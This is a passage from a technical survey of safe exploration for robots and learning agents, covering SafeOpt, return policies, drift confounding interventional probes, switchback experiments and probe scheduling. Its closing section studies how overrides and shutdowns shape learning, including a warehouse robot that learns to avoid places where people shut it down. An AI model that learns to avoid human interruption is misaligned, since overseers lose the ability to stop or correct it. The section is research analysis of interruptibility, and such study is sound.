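The method rewards informative inputs, but this alone may leave some weights poorly known. Liu and Khosravi therefore add a small random perturbation to every input, such as a uniform draw between −a and a, and tighten the safety limits to leave room for it. They prove that the remaining uncertainty then tends to zero, however small the perturbation. The perturbation is essentially the logged random signal from the earlier comparison of probing methods, with a safety guarantee added. The proof applies to the long run, so a short probe with a small signal can still miss weak effects.

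In one simulation, the controller had to follow a target that rose to 240 while the output limit was 200. In the run that Liu and Khosravi show, the output stayed within the limit and returned to the target when the target came back into range. The output followed the target poorly at first because the controller was still cautious and exploring. The uncertainty set shrank markedly once there were more observations than unknown weights.

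Computation time may be an obstacle on real machines. In an example with only two weights, the full optimisation took about 27 seconds on average. An approximation cut this to 0.26 seconds, which is still slightly too slow for a robot arm that takes five commands a second.

The method also implies a safe action. Liu and Khosravi assume that the system is stable, meaning that the effects of past inputs fade. Sending no input therefore returns the system to rest, and this is safe as long as the output stays within its limits while those effects fade. A heated tank is stable in this sense, but a drone that receives no input falls. The guarantee also depends on the prior. If the tester's distribution over the weights is too narrow or centred in the wrong place, the first uncertainty set may not contain the true weights, and the first "safe" input may not be safe.

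### Widening the safe set one test at a time

SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting with as few tests as possible. It needs one or more safe settings and a lowest acceptable score from the tester, but no equations of motion, and it tries other settings one by one.

After each test, SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that gives an estimated score μ for every setting and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the settings already tested. In the version by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, a setting counts as safe if

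μ − βσ ≥ lowest acceptable score

where β sets how cautious the algorithm is. Among the safe settings, SafeOpt considers those that might be the best and those that might extend the safe set if the test goes well. It then tests the one with the greatest uncertainty.

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to try the method on a real robot, a small Parrot quadrotor. They tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and to its speed. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would have crashed the drone. In each test, the drone had five seconds to move one metre and was scored on accuracy and low effort.

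The algorithm kept its first few tests close to the starting combination, then took larger steps. After 30 tests, it had found a fast and smooth controller without trying any combination that scored below the acceptable minimum. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started where its uncertainty was greatest, in this case with an unstable controller.

The score measures safety only indirectly. It works for crashes, because an unstable controller usually scores badly if the test is long enough, but a drone could score well while passing very close to a person. For probing, the tester should therefore use a score that measures safety directly. On the factory bench, the setting could be the size of the random commands, and the score could be the smallest distance between the arm and an obstacle during a run. SafeOpt would then start with small commands and gradually increase their size.

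### The constant nobody knows

SafeOpt's guarantee requires β to be large enough that, with high probability, the true score lies within βσ of the estimate for every setting and after every test. There is a formula for such a β, but it contains an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the true function. This norm roughly measures how strongly and how rapidly the score varies across settings, relative to what the Gaussian process assumes.

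Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, argue that nobody knows how to derive such a bound from the kind of knowledge engineers have. As far as they could tell, every existing implementation had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4; Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2.

To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated an artificial function whose norm they knew. They ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each way of choosing β and counted the runs that tested at least one unsafe setting:

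| Choice of β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the correct norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm that is too small | 1,338 |

The formula was supposed to keep unsafe runs below 1%, or 100 out of 10,000. Entering a very large norm as a precaution doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the uncertainty so wide that the safe set may never grow.

These counts come from a single artificial function and include tests that fell only slightly below the threshold, so they don't predict how often drones would crash. But in a separate check on 100 such functions, the band with β = 2 failed to contain the whole function in 27% of data sets on average. The successful drone trial is only weak evidence of safety because it was a single optimisation of 30 tests, which would have a 71% chance of being safe even if 29% of optimisations were unsafe.

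A tester also can't find the right β by trial and error, because a wrong value may cause the accident the method is supposed to prevent.

Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called LoSBO that keeps the Gaussian process for choosing informative tests but not for judging safety. It needs a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how steeply the score can change, and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a test with score y, any setting at distance d from the tested one is safe if

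y − E − L × d ≥ lowest acceptable score

Suppose random commands at 20% of full size brought the arm within 30 cm of an obstacle. The measured distance can be off by 5 cm, and the arm has to stay at least 10 cm away, so the tester has 15 cm to spare. If raising the commands by ten percentage points brings the arm at most 5 cm closer, the tester can go up to 50%. The arm is certain to stay far enough away if the limits on measurement error and added movement are both correct. But if ten percentage points can bring the arm 10 cm closer, commands at 50% could make it hit the obstacle.

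*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the same objection applies to LoSBO, because its two limits are also unknown and estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and gives a safety proof for the resulting method. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, proposes getting the Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge and detailed simulations.

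For a probing phase, the Lipschitz constant seems the better choice because an engineer can reason about how much closer an arm gets when its commands grow by 10%, while hardly anyone has an intuition about an RKHS norm. Someone still has to get the constant right before the first test.

### Going only where there is a way back

SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other between tests, but a robot has to travel between places. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that a safe place is useful to a moving agent only if a safe path leads to it and away from it. For example, a rover at the bottom of a crater may be undamaged but unable to get out.

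*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the possibility of return. Most exploration algorithms at the time assumed that an agent could eventually get from any state to any other, so that no mistake was permanent. This assumption fails for real machines, which can break or get stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel compare safe exploration to a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough that the helicopter would survive if the motor were switched off.

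Under this definition, an agent may follow an exploration policy only if, when recalled at a random moment, it could return home with probability at least δ. The agent therefore needs a return policy as well as an exploration policy. The tester supplies the home state and a probability distribution over possible environments.

To return reliably, an agent must be able to identify a way back, not just have one. Suppose a rover knows that one of two ramps leads out of a valley and the other ends in deep sand, but it doesn't know which is which. A way out certainly exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of picking it.

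Averaging over the possible worlds can also mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rover's wheels can climb a slope on the way home. In the average world, each attempt succeeds half the time, so ten attempts would almost certainly get the rover home. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or none does, so the chance of getting home after ten attempts is still 50%.

The tester also cannot rely on a list of safe states. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, so safety depends on what the agent does before and afterwards.

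The paper proves that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. Its algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to check. It uses the average world but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move has probability p of being possible, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the agent is sure either way and largest when p is one half. The algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. In the paper's small test worlds, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary, so the algorithm treated a 20% risk of getting stuck as if it were 40%.

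Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a height map of a real area of Mars, two kilometres by one. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
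|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. So requiring a rover to be able to return can help exploration as well as limit it. When the required chance of return was below 98%, the usual trade-off appeared, and a rover with weaker requirements explored more. A rover required to be certain of returning had no permissible way to explore. These results describe one area of Mars, and few space agencies would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover.

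*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined the return requirement with SafeOpt's confidence bounds. Murali and colleagues later reduced the computation by replacing the Gaussian process with a simpler estimate whose update time stays constant as the agent collects data. On artificial grids and Martian terrain data, their agent found nearly three times as many safe states as an agent with a Gaussian process, and never entered an unsafe one. Their method assumes that the agent starts in a safe area, knows exactly where each action will take it and, as in LoSBO, has a correct Lipschitz constant.

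A return policy that can always get an arm back to its starting pose would also let the arm reset itself between the 160 probing runs of Interventional Boundary Discovery.

### When the machine has changed

All of these guarantees assume that the machine still behaves as it did when the tester described or measured it. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn and now deliver only 0.8 m/s², 20% less than the value the filter uses. The filter's arithmetic is correct, but with this outdated value it lets the cart reach 1.5 m/s at 1.375 m from the wall after five worst-case steps. The cart now needs 1.5²/(2 × 0.8) = 1.41 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s.

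A run can end safely despite such a fault. If the draws are all zero and the cart coasts for thirteen steps, it is 70 cm from the wall when it has to brake. With worn brakes it needs 62.5 cm, so it still stops in time. A tester who records only whether the cart hit the wall could repeat this run many times without noticing that the brakes are weak.

Yang, Zheng and Li state the general condition. Their uncertain model predicts a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they call the model well-calibrated if that set always contains the true next state. If the agent is safe in every predicted case, it is then safe in the real one. A model that allows only for brakes at full strength no longer meets this condition when the brakes are worn.

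Learning can make a machine more vulnerable to change. In the second simulated flight, the drone narrowed the range for one drag coefficient from 0–0.80 to 0.25–0.34. If damage later raised the true value to 0.5, the original range would still cover it but the learned range would not, and the drone would fly with tubes that were too narrow. Liu and Khosravi's proof relies on uncertainty sets that can only shrink, so the sets cannot expand to account for a change. In the original SafeOpt and in LoSBO, a setting that has entered the safe set never leaves it, even if the battery has since run down.

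New measurements may eventually reveal the change. For example, the drone's data could rule out every drag coefficient in the learned range. But the drone would have to collect those data while relying on the wrong range.

The most direct protection is a margin. If the cart's filter had used a braking deceleration of 0.8 m/s² from the start, it would have blocked the fifth step, and the cart would have stopped in time. In the worst case, this margin allows one fewer random action. A tester can also check the escape before each batch of runs by braking the cart from a known speed far from the wall and measuring how far it rolls. For methods that learn a range, the tester can widen it again after a repair, a collision or a long break. None of these measures protects against brakes that fail suddenly during a run by more than the margin allows.

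## How a changing causal structure breaks the test

Changes in the factory can make a probe's result wrong, as well as making the probe dangerous, as worn brakes can. Interventional Boundary Discovery compares 80 baseline runs with 80 randomised runs and attributes any difference to the actions. If something else in the factory changes between the two sets, the tester will attribute the effect of that change to the actions too.

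### What can change

Sometimes an arrow in the causal graph appears or disappears, as when a motor's cable comes loose. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (Rabel and Runge, 2025) gives the examples of a closed window, which stops heat exchange, and damaged insulation, which lets electric current flow where it couldn't before.

An effect can also get weaker or stronger while its arrow stays in place, as when a hot motor delivers less force. This can make some causal discovery methods fail. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the effect equals 0.3 times the cause plus noise in one data set and 0.7 times the cause plus noise in another. A standard method can tell cause from effect in either data set alone, but not in the two combined.

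A distractor can also change all by itself, like a thermometer that becomes noisier as its battery runs low.

Contact between objects need not count as a change in the causal graph, though it can look like one. A gripper moves a block only when the two touch. Seitzer and colleagues represent this with two kinds of graph. The global graph has an arrow wherever an interaction is possible, however rarely it happens, and a local graph keeps only the arrows that are active in a particular situation. When the gripper reaches the block, the local graph gains an arrow and the global graph stays the same. Influence in this sense depends on the situation, not on the action chosen. A gripper that is next to the block and moves away still has influence over it, because a different action would have pushed the block.

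Researchers who study changing systems divide time into regimes, but they disagree on what starts a new one. In *SpaceTime* (2025), a new regime starts whenever the mechanism that produces a variable changes. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) requires the causal graph to change. A motor that loses a third of its strength enters a new regime under the first definition but not the second. Both definitions allow an old regime to return, such as the day shift each morning.

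### A false positive from a drifting distractor

The test that Liu and colleagues propose requires a fixed graph. If it runs in two blocks, with all the baseline runs first, every distractor must also behave the same way in both blocks.

Take a machine with 6 controllable dimensions and 50 distractors, the same numbers as in one of Liu and colleagues' simulated tasks. Between the two blocks, one distractor's summary Δ (its average step-to-step change) drifts by half of its standard deviation from run to run. With 80 runs in each branch,

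t = 0.5 / √(1/80 + 1/80) ≈ 3.2

which gives a p-value of about 0.002, or 0.006 after the correction for three gaps. If the six controllable dimensions have smaller p-values, the distractor ranks seventh. Its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.05 × 7/56 = 0.00625, so it passes, and the mask keeps a reading that the agent can't affect. Chance moves t up or down by about 1 in any given probe, so a distractor with this much drift passes roughly half the time.

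A drift of half a standard deviation is small. If a sensor's reading is pure noise, drawn fresh at every step, its one-step Δ has a standard deviation of about 6% between 200-step runs, so the noise has to grow by only 3% between the blocks to produce the false positive above.

Drift also tends to affect many sensors at once, as when a building warms up. If all 50 distractors drifted by half a standard deviation and their other fluctuations were independent, the test would keep about 37 of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction makes this worse because its threshold rises with the number of readings that pass.

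Slow changes in level mostly have little effect on Δ. If a thermometer's reading rises by two degrees over the whole probe, it changes by a tiny amount per step, and by the same amount in both branches. But the tests on each run's average level, which Liu and colleagues recommend adding when in doubt, are extremely sensitive to slow drift. If the reading simply rises steadily through 80 baseline runs and then 80 randomised ones, the level test gives a t of about 22. A tester who follows this advice on real hardware, and still does all the baseline runs before the randomised ones, will mistake such drift for an effect of the arm on the temperature.

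Liu and colleagues' simulations could not expose this problem. They included distractors that drift, with a ramp that rises quickly and then levels off, but the ramp depends only on the time since the run began, so it is the same in both branches. Drift harms the test only when it continues from one run to the next.

The underlying fault is that the timing of the runs creates a confounder. Random commands remove the shift schedule's effect on the action. But if all the baseline runs come before lunch and all the randomised runs come after, the time of day determines which branch a run belongs to and also affects the thermometer reading.

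### Effects that are there only part of the time

Change can also hide a real effect. If a motor's cable has contact in only a fraction f of the randomised runs, the average difference between the branches shrinks to f times its full size. The number of runs needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the tester needs about 1/f² times as many.

If the default probe would detect a joint's effect with 80% probability, a cable that works only half the time lowers that probability to about 12%. Raising it back to 80% would take about 320 runs per branch instead of 80.

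Detecting the gripper's effect on the block takes less data if the block's sensor is quiet. The formula 1/f² assumes that the reading fluctuates anyway and that the effect has to stand out from those fluctuations. A block that lies still until the gripper knocks it has almost no background noise. If every knock moves it by a similar amount, about ten runs with a knock out of 80 are enough for the test to keep it, and halving the share of runs with contact only doubles the data needed. The difficulty is getting any contact at all. Seitzer and colleagues remark that a random policy doesn't yield interesting data in most environments, and an arm that moves at random may hardly ever touch the block.

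A change in strength can cancel an effect even when the causal arrow is present throughout. In the linear example used earlier, the controllable measurement changed by an average of 2.59 per step under the baseline policy and 3.00 under random commands. If the motor heats up and loses 35% of its strength before the randomised block begins, the average under random commands drops to about 2.59. The two branches then look the same, even though the agent controls the measurement in every run.

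### Mixing the runs

The simplest remedy is to interleave the baseline and randomised runs in random order, so that time of day no longer determines the branch. A drifting distractor is then equally likely to be high in either branch, so its expected difference between them is zero. The motor that loses strength does so in both branches, and the test measures its average effect.

Interleaving takes almost no effort on a robot, where switching between the two policies takes a line of code. The drift still adds noise to the data. In the worked example, a jump of half a standard deviation halfway through the probe adds about 6% to the variance, so the tester needs about 6% more runs.

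Pairing removes most of this noise as well. The tester groups the runs into consecutive pairs and flips a coin for each pair to decide which run is randomised. Slow drift hardly changes anything within a pair. Strict alternation would also put one run of each kind in every pair, but it could coincide with a periodic disturbance. At five commands a second, a run of 200 steps takes 40 seconds. If a compressor under the bench switches on for 40 seconds out of every 80, it could be on during every randomised run and off during every baseline run.

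The logged random signal from the earlier comparison already has this protection because its value is drawn anew at every step, so it doesn't correlate with slow drift.

### A test that needs no stationarity

Welch's t-test still assumes that the runs are independent, which they aren't under drift. Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, developed a test that doesn't need this assumption. They wanted to analyse experiments by a hedge fund that spent a year randomly assigning orders to human traders or computer algorithms. Markets drift constantly, and there was no second, identical market to use for comparison.

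They treat everything except the coin flips as fixed. A tester who makes 80 pairs of runs could have drawn any of 2⁸⁰ sequences of baseline and randomised runs, but sees the outcomes under only one of them. The test starts from what they call the sharp null hypothesis, that every outcome would have been the same under every sequence. If that is true, the tester also knows the outcomes under all the other sequences, because they are the same as the observed ones.

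For each reading, the tester calculates the difference between the branches, then flips the 80 coins again on a computer, relabels the same recorded runs accordingly, and recalculates the difference. The tester repeats this several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of relabellings that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If the reading drifted, jumped or became noisier during the probe, those changes are in the recorded data and therefore in the relabelled data too.

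The sharp null hypothesis suits this test well, though it is often an odd thing to test elsewhere because a medicine, for example, may help some people and harm others. A distractor is by definition a reading that no sequence of actions would have changed, so the hypothesis is exactly true for every distractor and the p-values are valid however strangely the distractors behave. This validity applies to each reading separately, and the corrections for testing 56 readings at once still have the weaknesses described earlier.

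The same reasoning explains why this test does not work with two fixed blocks. If the baseline runs always come first, there is only one possible sequence and nothing to compare it with. If a coin flip decides which block comes first, there are two possible sequences, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 1. With 56 readings and three gaps, a reading that has to pass on its own needs a p-value below about 0.0003, which takes at least 13 separate coin flips.

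Bojinov and Shephard also describe a way to recover precision when the outcomes drift. The tester subtracts from each outcome a prediction based only on information from before the coin flip. The simplest prediction is the previous outcome. If the thermometer climbs by two degrees over 160 runs, subtracting the previous run's average leaves about 0.01 degrees of drift in each run. A bad prediction makes the test less precise but not invalid.

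### When one run spills into the next

Interleaving makes slow effects harder to detect. In the earlier example, the motors' electrical cabinet sits at 31 degrees under random commands and 28 degrees under the baseline policy. If the cabinet needs ten minutes to get about two thirds of the way to a new temperature, a single 40-second run barely warms it. With the runs mixed, the cabinet stays around 29.5 degrees in both branches, and the difference between them shrinks from 3 degrees to about a tenth of a degree, even though the motors do heat the cabinet.

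Statisticians call this carry-over and have dealt with it for decades. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) cites studies from 1938 and 1941 in which researchers alternated dairy cows' diets and measured each cow's milk yield. A design that repeatedly switches one treatment on and off for a whole system is now called a switchback. Ride-hailing companies use it to test prices because charging half the customers in a city a new price would also affect the other half.

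In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) worked out how often to flip the coin that decides the treatment. They assume that a treatment affects outcomes for only m further periods. Flipping too often leaves few stretches in which the old treatment has worn off, while flipping too seldom leaves few independent comparisons. The design with the smallest worst-case error uses a fair coin, flipped about every m periods, with a double-length stretch at the beginning and at the end. For twelve periods and a carry-over of two, the flips come before periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

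Half an hour is a reasonable carry-over time for the cabinet, since only about 5% of the old temperature difference is left by then. The default probe lasts an hour and three quarters, which is less than four of these periods. To get the 13 coin flips mentioned above, the tester would have to run the arm for seven and a half hours.

A wrong guess about m does limited damage. In one of Bojinov and colleagues' simulations, each treatment added 1 to the outcome in its own period and in the next two, so the full effect was 3:

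| Carry-over assumed by the tester | Average estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period (too short) | 2.02 | 4.0 |
| 2 periods (correct) | 3.02 | 8.0 |
| 3 periods (too long) | 3.01 | 11.9 |

Guessing too small a value for m biases the estimate, and guessing too large a value makes it noisier. The randomisation test stays valid in either case, so a tester who only wants to know whether an effect exists can still use it with the wrong m, though it loses some power.

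The effect of heat fades gradually, though, rather than ending after a fixed time. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that assuming a fading effect ends after a fixed number of periods can leave a noticeable bias. Hu and Wager allow for effects that fade exponentially without quite reaching zero, in a system whose other conditions may change arbitrarily. They prove that the error of an ordinary switchback then shrinks no faster than the cube root of its length, so halving the error takes at least eight times as much data, compared with four times without carry-over. Discarding the measurements just after each switch reduces the eightfold requirement to slightly more than fourfold.

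The best switching rate also depends on which effect the tester wants to measure. According to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), fewer switches work better when carry-over is long, and more work better when the immediate effect is large. A bench has both fast and slow effects, because joints respond within a step and cabinets within an hour. No single schedule suits both, so it seems sensible to do one probe with short mixed runs for the fast readings and a longer probe for the slow ones.

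Johari, Peng and Xing (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator*, flip a coin at every step instead of switching in blocks, which they consider awkward to set up and tune. Comparing only the immediate outcomes would be badly wrong, sometimes by as much as the effect itself, so they compare the sums of the outcomes over the next k steps after each flip. A larger k captures more of the delayed effect but adds more noise. They tested this on simulations of a hospital emergency department and of New York taxis, where demand changes through the day. With a well-chosen k, it had less bias and less noise than a switchback. The equivalent test for an arm would choose at random, at each step, between the policy's action and a random one, and measure how much each reading changes over the next k steps.

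### Methods that model the change

Another approach is to keep the existing data and account for change in the analysis. Huang and colleagues' method, CD-NOD, treats time as another variable. It first checks which readings depend on time even when other readings are held constant, and marks their mechanisms as changing. It then looks for links between pairs of readings, holding time constant where necessary. This removes links that exist only because two readings drifted together.

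CD-NOD can't fix a probe that runs in two blocks, one for each branch. Holding time constant also holds the branch constant, which leaves nothing to compare. The tester could assume that drift is smooth and look for a sudden jump at the switch between blocks, but a door that opened at that moment would invalidate the result. The tester therefore has to choose a suitable order for the runs before collecting any data.

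The method has limits even when the probe is well ordered. It assumes that any hidden common cause is a smooth function of time, which fits the shift schedule poorly because the schedule jumps at six in the evening. Although Huang and colleagues allow links to appear and vanish, Zan and colleagues point out that CD-NOD returns a single summary graph. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023) similarly objects that the method captures shifting parameters but not links that come and go, reverse direction or change their delay. This matters for a mask because an arrow that was present on Monday and gone by Tuesday should not count as controllable on Wednesday.

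Regime-based methods try to recover when each regime holds. The algorithm of Zan and colleagues first assigns moments to regimes at random. It then repeatedly works out a causal graph for each regime, uses each graph to predict the readings, and moves every moment to the regime whose graph predicts its readings best. The algorithm predicts each reading from its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, because predictions from the causes alone suffer more when the graph contains mistakes.

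Zan and colleagues assume that the user knows how many regimes there are. They also require a minimum number of steps of data for each regime: (2 × longest delay + 1) × number of readings. For 56 readings and delays of up to ten steps, the minimum is 1,176 steps, or about six runs. Collecting that much data is feasible, but a fault that lasts only three runs would not provide enough.

Rabel and Runge raise two deeper objections to finding the regimes first. The first is that if ten links can each be on or off independently, a method that assigns a regime to the system as a whole has to sort the data among 1,024 possible combinations. The second is that the sorting always contains some errors. These don't matter with little data, but with a lot of data the tests for links become sensitive enough to detect them, so the results in Rabel and Runge's simulations got worse on large data sets.

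Rabel and Runge propose skipping the regimes and asking the simpler question of whether each pair of variables is always independent, always dependent, or sometimes one and sometimes the other. That is close to what a tester needs to know about each reading. But they stress that data alone can't determine, in full generality, whether a system is stationary. Every method has to assume something about how systems change, for example that regimes last a while.

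These methods were designed for observational data. A tester who randomises the actions already knows the direction of every causal arrow from the motors, and can check for change more directly by estimating each effect separately in the first and second halves of an interleaved probe. But the difference between the two estimates has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so the tester will notice a change only if it is about twice as large as the smallest effect the probe can detect.

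### When the probe causes the change

Heat from the motors fades within the hour, but some effects of a probe are permanent. Half an hour of violent random commands may loosen a gear, and every later run, in either branch, then takes place on a slightly different machine. Waiting doesn't help, because the gear stays loose. Hu and Wager's results don't cover such cases, since they assume that the effects of past actions on the system gradually fade.

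People also remember what the arm did. Suppose the arm's actions in the first randomised run cause the operator to move their chair away from the bench and leave it there for the day. The operator's position is then controllable under Liu and colleagues' definition. But in an interleaved probe, the chair is away from the bench in nearly every run of both branches, so the test finds no effect. A probe with the baseline block first would detect the effect, but it would also report one if the operator had moved the chair for an unrelated reason.

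The opposite happens when people get used to the arm. If an operator steps back during the first ten randomised runs and then stops reacting, the effect is real but appears in only one eighth of the randomised runs. By the formula above, detecting it reliably would take about 64 times as much data as detecting a reaction that never wore off, and most of the additional runs would contain no reaction.

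If an effect lasts longer than the probe, the tester has to randomise something larger than a run. With several similar benches, the tester can flip a coin to decide which ones get random commands on a given day. With only one bench, the coin can decide whether it gets random commands that day, but the 13 flips then take two weeks, and a gear loosened one day will still be loose the next. Inspections and maintenance records are better than a probe for studying damage that accumulates slowly.

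### How often to probe again

Interleaving protects the result only while the probe lasts. Hu and Wager illustrate this with an experiment that runs through December 2025. It measures a policy's effect under that month's conditions, including its weather and holidays, so estimating the effect in July requires further assumptions. Estimating a mask's effect after the probe ends also requires further assumptions.

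The best interval between probes balances the time lost to probing against the performance lost to an outdated mask. Let c be the number of steps of useful work lost to each probe, λ the average number of relevant changes per step, and L the share of its normal performance that the agent loses while its mask is outdated.

If the tester probes every T steps, probing costs c/T per step. A change arrives during an interval with probability of about λT, and on average it arrives halfway through, so the agent works with a wrong mask for the remaining T/2 steps. This loses λT × L × T/2 per interval, or λLT/2 per step. The total cost per step is

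c/T + λLT/2

and it is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(λL))

With Liu and colleagues' 32,000 steps for c, one change every 10 million steps and a loss of one half, T is about 1.1 million steps. The agent then spends 2.8% of its time on probes and loses another 2.8% to outdated masks. Here is how the interval responds when one of the numbers changes, for an arm that takes five commands a second:

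| Situation | Best interval in steps | In time |
|---|---|---|
| Values above | 1.1 million | 2.6 days |
| Changes ten times as frequent | 360,000 | 20 hours |
| Outdated mask costs only 2% of performance | 5.7 million | 13 days |
| A probe takes only 100 steps | 63,000 | 3.5 hours |

The interval depends on the square root of λ, so a rough estimate of λ is good enough. If the tester's estimate is off by a factor of four, the interval is off by a factor of two, and the total loss rises by a quarter.

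The value of L depends heavily on which mistake the mask contains. In Liu and colleagues' reaching task with 100 distractors, the mask kept about one distractor too many, and the agent scored 907, against 925 with a perfect mask. With 50 distractors, a rival method chose six readings, including two distractors, and the agent scored 28. Liu and colleagues attribute the low score to the two distractors, but the rival method could keep exactly six readings, so it must also have left out two that the agent controls, and that seems the likelier cause. If so, failing to notice that an arrow has disappeared does little harm, while missing a new arrow to a hidden reading can ruin the agent's performance. These agents trained with the faulty mask from the start, so their scores are only a rough guide to what happens when a good mask goes out of date.

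The rate λ is harder to know in advance. A tester can estimate it by comparing successive masks, but masks can also differ by chance. In the task with 50 distractors, Liu and colleagues' precision of 0.97 means that roughly one probe in five kept a distractor by mistake. Two probes of an unchanged machine would therefore disagree about a third of the time, so a tester who gets a different mask should repeat the probe before concluding that the machine has changed. If ten intervals of 1.1 million steps pass without a confirmed change, λ is probably below one per 3.8 million steps.

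The formula also assumes that changes come at a steady rate and that probes do no harm. Wear speeds up as a machine ages, so the interval between probes should shrink over the years, and a new probe is needed immediately after a collision. The value of c should include the expected harm from each probe. If one probe in a thousand breaks something that takes the equivalent of 10 million steps to repair, c rises by 10,000 steps and the best interval lengthens to 1.3 million steps.

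Waiting for the agent to notice a change is a poor alternative, because the mask hides the readings that would reveal it. If the agent becomes able to knock over a cup that the mask hides, it may notice that its rewards have dropped, but it can't find out why. A reading that the agent no longer controls is easier to deal with because it stays visible.

The tester should therefore keep recording all the readings, including those hidden from the agent, and have a separate program monitor them. Adding a small, logged random signal to the agent's ordinary actions would let that program check continuously whether the hidden readings respond, without a separate probing phase. The program would need a strict threshold, because checking 50 hidden readings once an hour at the usual 5% level would produce about 60 false alarms a day.

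## What overridden actions teach an agent that is still learning

If an agent is still learning from rewards while a tester overrides it, each overridden step involves two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the machine executed. The learning program has to credit one of them with the outcome. A poor choice can teach the agent that its actions hardly matter, or that it should avoid places where people override it.

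### Proposed and executed actions

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button always earns a reward of 1 and the right button always earns 0. On a randomly chosen fraction q of the steps, a fair coin flip replaces the agent's choice.

If the program credits the proposed action, the average reward for proposing left is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

and the average for proposing right is q/2. The apparent difference between the buttons shrinks from 1 to 1 − q. If the program credits the executed action, left averages 1 and right averages 0 whatever q is, so the difference stays at 1.

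When q is small, the agent still learns that left is better, only more slowly. But in the randomised branch of Interventional Boundary Discovery, q is 1, so an agent that credits rewards to the actions it proposed will rate both buttons equally.

Overrides that depend on what the agent is doing can reverse the agent's ranking of its actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it indoors, for a reward of 0. If the robot learns from these shutdowns as part of the job, carrying boxes averages only 0.5, so it stays inside and sorts.

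It is sometimes better to credit an outcome to the action the agent proposed than to the one executed. If a safety filter will stay in place permanently, the agent benefits from learning what happens when it proposes an action the filter blocks. The choice depends largely on whether the override will remain after deployment.

### Algorithms that ignore overrides

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out how common learning algorithms respond to having their actions changed. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their modified-action version adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the machine executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this function can depend on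 the whole policy, it covers supervisors who inspect the agent's plans as well as random overrides, filters and damaged motors.

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. In Langlois and Everitt's versions, each step moves the estimate for the executed action towards

reward + γ × value of the next state

where γ is the discount per step. The algorithms differ in how they value the next state:

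| Algorithm | Value of the next state | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest Q of any action there | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q of an action drawn from the agent's policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q of the action the machine executes next | Adapts to future ones, ignores the current one |
| Evolution strategies | None; they compare the total rewards of whole policies | Adapt to all of them |

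So crediting the executed action is not enough. In the warehouse, empirical Sarsa would still give a low value to being outside, because the next executed action there is often a shutdown.

Earlier researchers suspected that on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, adapt to overrides and that off-policy algorithms don't. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but doesn't adapt to overrides.

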